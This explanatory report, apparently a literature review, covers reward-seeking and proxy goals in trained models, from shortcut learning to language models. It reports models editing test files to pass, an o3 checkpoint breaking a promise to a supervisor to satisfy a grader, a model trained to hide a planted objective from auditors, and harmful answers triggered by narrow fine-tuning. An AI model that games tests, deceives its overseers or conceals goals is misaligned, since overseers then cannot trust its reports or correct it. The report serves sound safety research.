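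On short Python tasks, every version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favoured the grader by 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. But on the other three sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues say this is because that version's training was the least successful of the three and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The user-pleasing version had still moved towards users compared with the original.

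That exception deserves more attention than the successes because it is the closest the experiment came to a model with two learned goals. Training had added a preference for users to an existing lean towards the grader. The sign of the gap showed only which was stronger, so an investigator who checked only the sign in the final model would have missed the preference for users on three of the four sets. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are therefore more informative than its sign in one version. They are also less sensitive to accidental differences between the documents, such as one authority being described more believably, because every version reads the same documents.

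A more independent check used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by means the designers didn't intend. Neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model may habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped because that worked in training, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may do honest work for as long as it expects honest work to score best.

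The table shows the average gap on comprehensions when the grader opposed each of the other three authorities.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why these models became more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops. The smaller change in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply. But the two models' gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader, users and leadership, and Kimi comes from a different company.

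### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over those tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. On ordinary agentic coding and on coding mixed with ethical dilemmas, the change was smaller, and for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative. Gaps among the other three authorities changed comparatively little and stayed near zero, so if the fictional EU law had little influence, as intended, the coding preferences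 of users and OpenAI's leadership also had little.

Those flat gaps alone don't rule out the simpler explanation that later checkpoints learned the documents better. In the additive example, doubling every weight would double the gap between the grader and the developers, but the gap between two authorities with equal weights would stay at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the later checkpoints' longer reasoning and several others, and found that none accounted for the rise. They think reinforcement learning caused it, because tracking the grader helps under almost any reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures.

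### When the grader's preference concerns honesty

Quotation marks and loops are easy to measure, but using the wrong ones harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

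| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so its sampling error is at most 6 points. The gap at the early checkpoint is therefore probably real, but the gap at the late checkpoint is far larger. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

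The documents did not teach the late checkpoint to lie. After learning that the grader wanted completion, it broke its promise about 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before any of this fine-tuning. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though in those documents the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below where it started, probably because they made honesty more prominent. This is another reason to compare two copies with each other and not with the original.

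One transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, suggests how the late checkpoint resolved the conflict. The model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model honestly gave up. It made the promise and broke it. The model had evidently learned what both authorities wanted, so ignorance of the leadership's wishes can't explain its choice.

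### The attempt with Olmo 3

The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and outsiders can't examine its checkpoints. Olmo 3 is a family of models with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test supplies the reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend on these checkpoints during a course in AI safety research, but did not find it.

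Several differences between the two settings could explain this. Before RLVR, Olmo 3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3* (2026) found that preference training sharply reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, and that RLVR raised it again. Preference training might also have weakened any tendency to think about graders, leaving less for RLVR to amplify.

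The tasks may matter too. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes coding tasks in which the model writes a Python program and test cases determine the reward, so the model can do little to affect its grade except solve the problem. Checkpoints from the o3 run often searched for grading scripts and read them, at least in later tests, so their training may have made information about the grader more useful. The o3 run was also probably much longer, and o3 is probably larger than any Olmo 3 model. A larger model may have a clearer concept of a grader for the documents to influence.

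A difference in fine-tuning is a less likely cause. vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while Højmark and colleagues changed all of o3's weights. But they also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

The method may have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment before their documents worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the fine-tuning was poor. Models often repeated the planted facts when asked directly but failed to use them in a complicated task. To test the method, researchers could train an Olmo model to please its grader and then fine-tune it on the same documents. If that model shows a large gap and the ordinary one doesn't, the null result is good evidence that the ordinary model isn't reward-seeking. This wouldn't contradict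 the o3 result, since RLVR could produce reward-seeking in one training run and not in another.

### Goals behind the same gap

Even a large and reliable grader gap fits more than one goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake (*terminal* reward-seeking) or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training (*instrumental* reward-seeking). *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* acknowledges that all results so far fit both. Written reasoning may not distinguish them either, because a model can write that it wants to please its grader without writing why.

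The list proposes changing a different belief, by teaching one copy of the model that graders can affect whether it achieves its long-term goal and teaching another copy that they can't. Instrumental reward-seeking should weaken in the second copy, but terminal reward-seeking should not. However, the investigator has to guess what the long-term goal is.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds more candidate goals. A model might pursue reinforcement of each action instead of a high score for the whole task, or it might pursue being deployed, regardless of reward. Either goal would also be consistent with good behaviour in training. A test that makes the model choose between the grader and the developers can't reveal these goals, because it ranks only the authorities the investigator included.

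### Searching for a goal nobody has named

An audit can start without such a list. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a goal in a language model and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. To plant the goal, they first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models (models that score outputs during training), such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other biases that it had encountered only in the documents, so its behaviour depended on its beliefs about what reward models score highly, which made it a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' terms.

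Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal. Anthropic later repeated the three stages of training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and attempts to expose the goal through conversation alone failed again.

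The successes are encouraging, but a planted goal is in one way easier to find than a naturally learned one. The training data contained documents spelling out the biases, so a team could find them by searching for the right words. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks leaves no such documents. The planted goal was also harder to find in another way, because the model had been trained to conceal it, and a goal that arises by accident may come with no such training.

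The audit also had a single right answer, so a team could stop once it found it. If a model has learned several goals, a team could correctly identify one that explains most of the odd behaviour and never look for the others. The user-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b suggests that a stronger goal can easily hide a weaker one. A harder exercise would use a model trained to have two goals that agree on most tasks, one stronger than the other, and measure how many teams report both.

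## Predicting which proxy training will strengthen

An auditor who starts with a finished model may find its strongest goal and miss a weaker one. It would help to know beforehand which proxies a training run tends to strengthen. Researchers have measured some regularities in image classifiers and small maze-solving agents. For language models, most predictions still come from theory.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

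A cue's *predictiveness* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In Waterbirds, the bird always indicates the right answer and the background indicates it 95% of the time, so a learner that selected cues only by predictiveness would ignore the background. Networks rely on the background anyway, probably because it fills much of the picture and is easy to recognise.

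In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which every cue matched the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which the cues no longer all matched it. The networks relied more on colour than on other cues in drawings of simple shapes, and more on ethnicity than on age or gender in photographs of faces.

Harshay Shah (not the Shah who wrote on goal misgeneralisation), Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the same tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find solutions that use the simplest features available. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. When a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label, their networks often used only the simple one. Scrambling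 the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the complex one changed almost nothing. In some tests, the bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with two cues, one more predictive and the other more available. They varied both properties and measured how far each model over-relied on the more available cue. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

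*Gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues described in *Gradient Starvation* (2021), is one reason an easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one. With the usual training loss for two classes, each example pushes a cue's weight by an amount proportional to

(strength of the cue) / (1 + e^m),

where m is the score for the right answer. At the start m is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. Once the easy cue has raised m to 3, the factor is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.047, so the harder cue gets less than a tenth of its original push.

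Examples on which the easy cue is wrong counteract this. Suppose a bird classifier has learned only the background, so that m is 3 and the factor is 0.047 when the background matches the bird. When the background doesn't match, m is −3 and the factor is 0.953. If 5% of the training pictures are mismatched, together they push the weight on the bill slightly harder than the other 95% do (0.05 × 0.953 = 0.048, against 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.045). This helps explain why a few contrary examples can matter so much, as they did in CoinRun.

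The size of the imbalance depends on the network. Suppose the background is twice as strong as the bill, the two always agree, and training stops when the score reaches 3. In a linear model that starts at zero, the background's weight grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score, so the background contributes 2.4 and the bill 0.6, a ratio of 4 to 1. In a simple layered model, a weight's growth is also proportional to its current size. If both weights start at 0.01, the background contributes 2.88 and the bill 0.12, a ratio of 24 to 1. Hermann and colleagues' linear models were less biased than the linear model in this example because their two cues sometimes disagreed, and the errors determined how much weight each cue received.

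Recent work suggests that availability also depends on how the network is trained. In the 2025 paper that disputed the bias towards texture, a modern training recipe made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape. In 2026, Alavi found the watermark only after retraining the network to ignore the background. This looks like starvation, but the network may have learned the watermark all along and given it too little weight for Alavi to notice.

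To predict which cue a new classifier will rely on most, an investigator could train small networks for each cue, on data in which only that cue predicts the label, and record how quickly they learn it. Comparing these speeds, and how often each cue fails in the real training data, should give a better forecast than judging by eye which cue looks simple.

### What 298 maze agents came to prefer

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to predict an agent's goals from its training. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies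 of each agent on a second goal, either red or black. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

These agents had never had to choose between two objects. Brown and Young tested them on every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran each agent 100 times in each of the 276 resulting environments.

Each object was given an Elo score, like a chess player's rating, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 points. This shows that each agent had fairly consistent preferences. It doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted those preferences from the agent's training, because the scores came from the agent's own choices.

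Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents learned to value the cross most readily and black least readily. Langosco and colleagues' agent had appeared to rely more on colour than shape, and Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers also relied more on colour, so neither cue is easier to learn in general. The differences may come from image size, the particular shapes or the colour encoding, which had a large effect in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes.

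Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the two goals shared no features. If the goals did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and it valued the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young note that this fits gradient starvation, since an agent that already values part of the new goal has less left to learn. When the goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly.

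### Working through the latent policy gradient

To explain these results, Brown and Young describe an agent by a short list of numbers w, one for each colour and shape. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates how training would change these numbers. A matrix S contains the *saliences*, which determine how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature also affects another. An object with features φ has the value φ · Sw, and the agent chooses between objects according to the difference in their values.

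Training on a goal with features φ changes the numbers from w₀ to

w = w₀ + [(v − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where v is the value that a fully trained agent gives its goal. The bracket contains the shortfall between that value and the goal's current value, and the update shares out the shortfall among the goal's features. The formula assumes that training runs to convergence with no other object in the maze.

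Suppose the shape has a salience of 2 and the colour a salience of 1, with no spillover. The agent starts with w₀ = (0, 0) and v is 5. Then:

1. The goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (2, 1).
2. The squared length of (2, 1) is 4 + 1 = 5, and the shortfall is 5 − 0 = 5, so the bracket equals 1.
3. The new numbers are w = (2, 1).
4. Multiplying by the saliences again makes the shape worth 2 × 2 = 4 and the colour 1 × 1 = 1.

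If the agent then must choose between an object with the right shape and one with the right colour, their values differ by 3, and it chooses the shape with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. The shape was only twice as salient as the colour but ended up with four times the value, for the same reason that the background contributed four times as much as the bill in the linear classifier.

The same formula reproduces the effects of a second stage. In this table every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1.

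| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the agent already values the red ring at 1, so the shortfall is only 4 and the ring ends up worth 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have reached on its own. The cross keeps its old value because nothing in the second stage involves it. The model therefore predicts that this agent, offered a red cross and a red ring, will go to the cross 69% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only the ring. In the last row, the agent learns almost nothing about black because the cross already supplies most of the value.

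Those figures come from invented saliences. To test the method, Brown and Young added 190 agents, for a total of 298. Some of the added agents had trained with a distractor object in the maze. Brown and Young fitted 57 settings, shared by all the agents, and compared the predicted preferences with the measured ones. The method fitted better than versions that ignored the first stage, the order of the stages or spillover between features. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two, which is good evidence that the method captures something about how goals form.

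However, the version that ignored the order did nearly as well as the full method, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. A version with interactions between pairs of features did worse, which is consistent with agents using colour and shape additively, although this version also left out spillover.

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't represent an agent that uses colour in some mazes and shape in others. Applying it to a new kind of agent requires first measuring the saliences, by training many similar agents and recording what they choose.

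### How rare the contrary cases can be

A model can also learn a proxy instead of the target because training contains too few situations in which the proxy fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a game level *distinguishing* if an agent can lose some of the true reward by pursuing the proxy there. They asked how rare these levels can be before an agent learns the proxy.

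Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may return that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general, but they show only that training can produce the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

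In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce it. *Regret* is how much less reward the agent gets than the best possible agent would. If an agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep supplying levels in which the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its reward is also within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

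They tested this on three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game, where most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

With ordinary training, the model learned the proxy instead of the target in the corner game and the keys game until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The threshold varies at least tenfold between games, so knowing how rare these levels are is not enough to predict whether the model will learn the proxy.

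Two methods played the part of the adversary:

- *Prioritised replay* keeps a store of levels. It samples new ones from the usual mix, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for training. It can't use a distinguishing level until it has sampled one.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also edits stored levels to make similar ones.

Each method estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from its best score so far on that level. The exact calculation solves the maze with an algorithm, which is possible only in simple games.

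In the corner game, every combination of method and estimate prevented the failure when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games even when only 0.001% of levels, or one in 100,000, were distinguishing. Prioritised replay with the practical estimate was the least robust overall. But in the keys game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom gets a high score by chance on levels with only three chests, so its best score was a poor estimate of what it could have achieved, and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

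The change from proxy to goal was also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of the trained agents in a single maze, placing the cheese in different positions. Agents trained with better methods, or with more levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, went to the cheese in more of those positions. An agent near the threshold may therefore follow the goal in some places and the proxy in others, much as Mini and colleagues' agent did.

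The method doesn't require naming the proxy in advance, but it needs levels where the proxy fails and the reward is still correct. The second condition is the problem for a language model that may have learned to pursue its grader's approval, because the training reward is the grader's score. A model that pursues that score has little or no regret on any level the adversary chooses.

### Motivations that earn the same reward

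The *behavioural selection model* is an attempt to predict motivations in this situation. It divides a model's behaviour into *cognitive patterns*, each defined as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). Some patterns are active only in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. How common it becomes also depends on its *prior*, which is how likely it was before any reinforcement.

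Calling a pattern a "motivation" in this model is a way of predicting what the system will do. It doesn't imply that the network contains a part that stores the motivation. The model describes three families of motivation that can all earn the highest reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something closely tied to being reinforced or deployed. Reward-seekers belong to this family.
- *Schemers* pursue a longer-term aim and behave well in training because that preserves their influence.
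- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives, each of which works in its own context, and which together produce the rewarded behaviour.

In this report, a "kludge" is a model that uses many proxies, each under different conditions. For example, a coding model might have one habit for failing tests, another for unclear instructions and a third for long files, without ever representing a grader.

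The intended motivation earns as much reward as competing motivations only if the grader never rewards anything the developers would object to. Redwood Research suggests that *inoculation prompting* could help when the grader is flawed. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this case, so a model that follows their wishes can also get the high score. Redwood considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because of such techniques.

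The selection rule predicts that training will weaken motivations that earn less reward, but by itself it can't rank the three families, since all of them earn the maximum reward. The ranking has to come from the priors or from how fast each motivation becomes effective.

### A race between two ways of reasoning

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research put the second possibility into equations in *Physics of RL*, a toy model of when training produces reward-seeking. Each of the model's attempts at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Three things change during training: how often the model reasons about reward, how well it scores when it does, and how well it scores when it doesn't. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it scores better than the alternative. Both kinds of attempt also improve with practice, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.

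In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage and takes over before ordinary skill catches up, or if it starts level with ordinary skill and improves faster. If ordinary skill catches up first, the initial advantage disappears and reward-seeking stops spreading.

A simplified example shows why training on several environments could change the result. Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, which is a log-odds of −4.6. Training on one environment raises the log-odds by 1 before ordinary skill catches up, so the share reaches only 2.7%. Now suppose the model trains on five such environments in turn, and the habit of thinking about reward carries over completely from one to the next, while ordinary skill must be learned again in each. The log-odds rise by 5 to about 0.4, and the share reaches 60%.

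*Physics of RL* finds the same tendency using fuller equations and simulations in which environments differ in similarity and difficulty. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

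These predictions depend on the simulations' assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skill. The simulations also assume that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it, which Meinke calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A reader of the post objected that the simulations include no penalty for learning a skill. If reward-seeking only works by calling on the ordinary skill for each task, there may be no reason to learn both. Variety in training should also strengthen useful general skills, not just reward-seeking, since a skill like arithmetic carries over between tasks very well and has nothing to do with reward.

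Meinke proposes testing the assumptions on small language models, where researchers can set the initial advantage and then measure how fast each kind of reasoning improves and how far it carries over. The measured grader gap grew across the o3 checkpoints, which is compatible with the toy model. But that run had no comparison run with less varied environments, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety.

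A proxy's starting probability may matter more than anything about how the proxies compete during training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, again in a toy model, in which strategies that are already common at the start of reinforcement learning become more common. This happens because training can reinforce only what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the argument to motivations, which reward cannot strengthen if the model never acts on them during training.

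*Select and Improve* (2026) provides experimental evidence that reinforcement learning selects among existing strategies. Earlier studies had seen models converge on one strategy. In these experiments, training could also lead a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, and choosing the right strategy sometimes mattered more to final performance than improving one. An investigator who wants to know which strategies reinforcement learning might combine should therefore look at what the model did before that training began.

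### Measuring the pressure on a trait

To connect such theories to real training runs, researchers need to measure what makes a trait more common. *Trait selection decomposition*, which Apollo Research published in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a framework for quantifying the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The researchers verified it empirically in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It also predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with Meinke's toy model, but agreement between two theories that share an author is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

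*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, uses an equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. Let T be the average level of a trait in a model's answers, s the trait score of an individual answer, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The *Price equation* then gives the change in one step as

T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s).

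The covariance is positive when the answers that training makes more likely tend to have more of the trait. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait scores. That term is zero here because each answer's score stays fixed.

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and training makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely.

| Answer | Probability before | Factor ω | Probability after |
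|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, flattering | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, plain | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%, although the grader rewards only correctness, because flattery happened to be correlated with correctness. If half the correct answers and half the wrong ones had been flattering, the covariance between flattery and reward would have been zero and the share would have stayed at 50%.

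*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* runs a version of this with a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, so every quantity can be calculated exactly. When the rewards stay the same and only the answers that carry the trait vary, the reward follows the same course each time but the trait follows different ones. Developers who watch only the reward curve therefore can't tell which traits are spreading.

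In this setting the equation is true by definition, so its agreement with the observed trait doesn't confirm a theory of training. It accounts for a change that has already happened. To forecast the next thousand steps, an investigator would also have to predict how the covariance will change, which may happen quickly. Once the wrong answers in the example have disappeared, every remaining answer is equally correct, so this pressure towards flattery is gone.

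### Can simplicity or counting predict motivations?

When several motivations earn the same reward, some researchers estimate their prior probabilities by counting them. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the argument that very many long-term aims would lead a model to behave well in training, but few motivations match what its developers intended. Training therefore seems more likely to produce one of those other aims, unless something else favours the intended motivation. Carlsmith gives more credence to a looser version, in which the number of such aims is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't yield a precise probability.

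Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. For 20 new yes-or-no questions there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely right. A large network could fit its training data and still produce any of them. Trained networks nevertheless do well on new data, so weighting every possibility equally leads to a false prediction.

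That objection succeeds against counting functions, but one can count weight settings instead, since many settings produce the same function. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions based on the favoured cues take up far more of the space of possible weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks learning simple logical functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Complex functions exponentially outnumber simple ones, but each simple function corresponds to so many more weight settings that the two effects cancel. Counting weight settings therefore gives much the same predictions as preferring simple functions.

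Researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell which motivations are simple. Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that are both simple and highly rewarded. A single aim that covers every task looks simpler than a long list of habits. Belrose and Pope object that this reasoning treats a network as general machinery with a slot into which training inserts a goal. If a model's apparent goal is only a summary of many learned habits, the length of its English description is weak evidence of how easily training produces it.

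Experiments on simpler systems show that networks prefer simple features strongly enough for the preference to be measured. But people have been poor at guessing which features a network will find simple. For example, agents that seemed to prefer yellow turned out to be responding to particular colour channels. Brown and Young could predict preferences in two-stage training because they had first measured the saliences in other agents. Nobody has comparable measurements for "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards".

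Language models also don't begin reinforcement learning with random weights. Pretraining has already made some ways of reasoning common and others very rare, so a count over all possible weights may be a poor guide to where a particular run will end up. To test this, researchers could take several pretrained checkpoints that differ in how often they reason about graders, and give each the same reinforcement learning on tasks where the grader and the developers agree. If the final grader gaps followed the starting frequencies, measuring those frequencies would predict the gaps better than either argument does. If every checkpoint ended with a similar gap, there would be much stronger evidence that training generally pushes models towards reward-seeking.

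## Estimating which proxy will decide behaviour after deployment

Which proxy decides a model's answers after release depends on the inputs the model receives, as well as on which proxies training strengthens. A measurement of which proxy dominates in testing therefore applies to deployment only if the inputs are similar or the investigator corrects for the difference.

### How the outcome can change when the model doesn't

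Suppose a bird classifier follows the background on 90% of conflict inputs and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of photographs are conflict inputs, it gets 90 of every 10,000 wrong. If the operator moves the camera to a park where 10% are conflict inputs, the same model gets 900 wrong, even though it still follows the background on 90% of conflict inputs.

The change looks smaller in overall accuracy. If the classifier also gets 1% of the other photographs wrong, its total error rises only about fivefold, from 1.9% to 9.9%.

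A change of context can reverse which proxy a model usually follows. Suppose a model always follows cue A in bright photographs and cue B in dark ones. If 80% of the conflict inputs are bright in testing but only 30% are in deployment, the model will follow A in 80% of conflicts during testing and 30% after deployment. A tester who concluded from accurate measurements that A dominates would be wrong about the deployed model.

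Those percentages must be shares of the conflict inputs, because the mix of all inputs can be quite different. Suppose 30% of deployment photographs are bright, and the cues conflict in 10% of bright photographs but only 2% of dark ones. Every 1,000 photographs then contain 30 bright conflicts and 14 dark ones, so A decides 68% of the conflicts.

### Working out the estimate

An investigator can estimate dominance after deployment as follows:

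1. List the contexts in which dominance differed during testing, and any others that deployment will bring.
2. Take a random sample of deployment inputs and label the context and cues of each.
3. Estimate how common each context is and how often the cues conflict in it.
4. Multiply the expected number of conflicts in each context by the dominance measured there, and add up the results.
5. For a context that nobody tested, allow any dominance from 0% to 100%.

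The table makes this estimate for 10,000 photographs. It uses the earlier example in which proxy A decided the model's behaviour in 95 of 100 conflicts on bright photographs and 15 of 100 on dark ones, and adds untested foggy photographs.

| Context | Photographs | Conflict rate | Conflicts | A's measured share | Conflicts A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 95% | 285 |
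| Dark | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | not tested | 0 to 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 7% | 700 | – | 330 to 430 |

A wins between 47% and 61% of the conflicts. Sampling error in the two measured shares adds about 25 photographs either way, which widens the range to between 44% and 65%. The investigator can say that A usually wins in bright photographs and B in dark ones, but shouldn't name a winner for fog or for the whole collection.

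The estimate is still useful even if it doesn't identify one proxy that will decide behaviour overall. If B is the target and A is a misleading proxy, A will cause errors on about 3% to 4.6% of all photographs. Knowing that error rate may be enough to decide whether to release the model.

The conflict rates are also uncertain. If the 10% rate for bright photographs comes from a sample of 300, its margin of error is about 3.5 points, so there could be between about 200 and 400 bright conflicts. In this example, labelling more deployment photographs would improve the error estimate more than running more conflict tests. Even if a sample of 300 contains no conflicts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

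Before release there are no deployment inputs to sample, so the investigator has to use a pilot or a simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation and monitoring of internal deployment among the company's methods. Either method can miss contexts that appear only once outsiders use the model.

### Contexts that come from the training data

Brightness is an obvious context to test, but language models can respond to contexts that few testers would think of. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment*, which tested remedies for the harmful answers that fine-tuning on insecure code or other narrow bad behaviour can cause. One remedy was to mix in harmless training data.

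In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip got harmful answers 8.7% of the time, and the same remark about a road trip got none.

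The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models a standard set of eight questions. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the models to write the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

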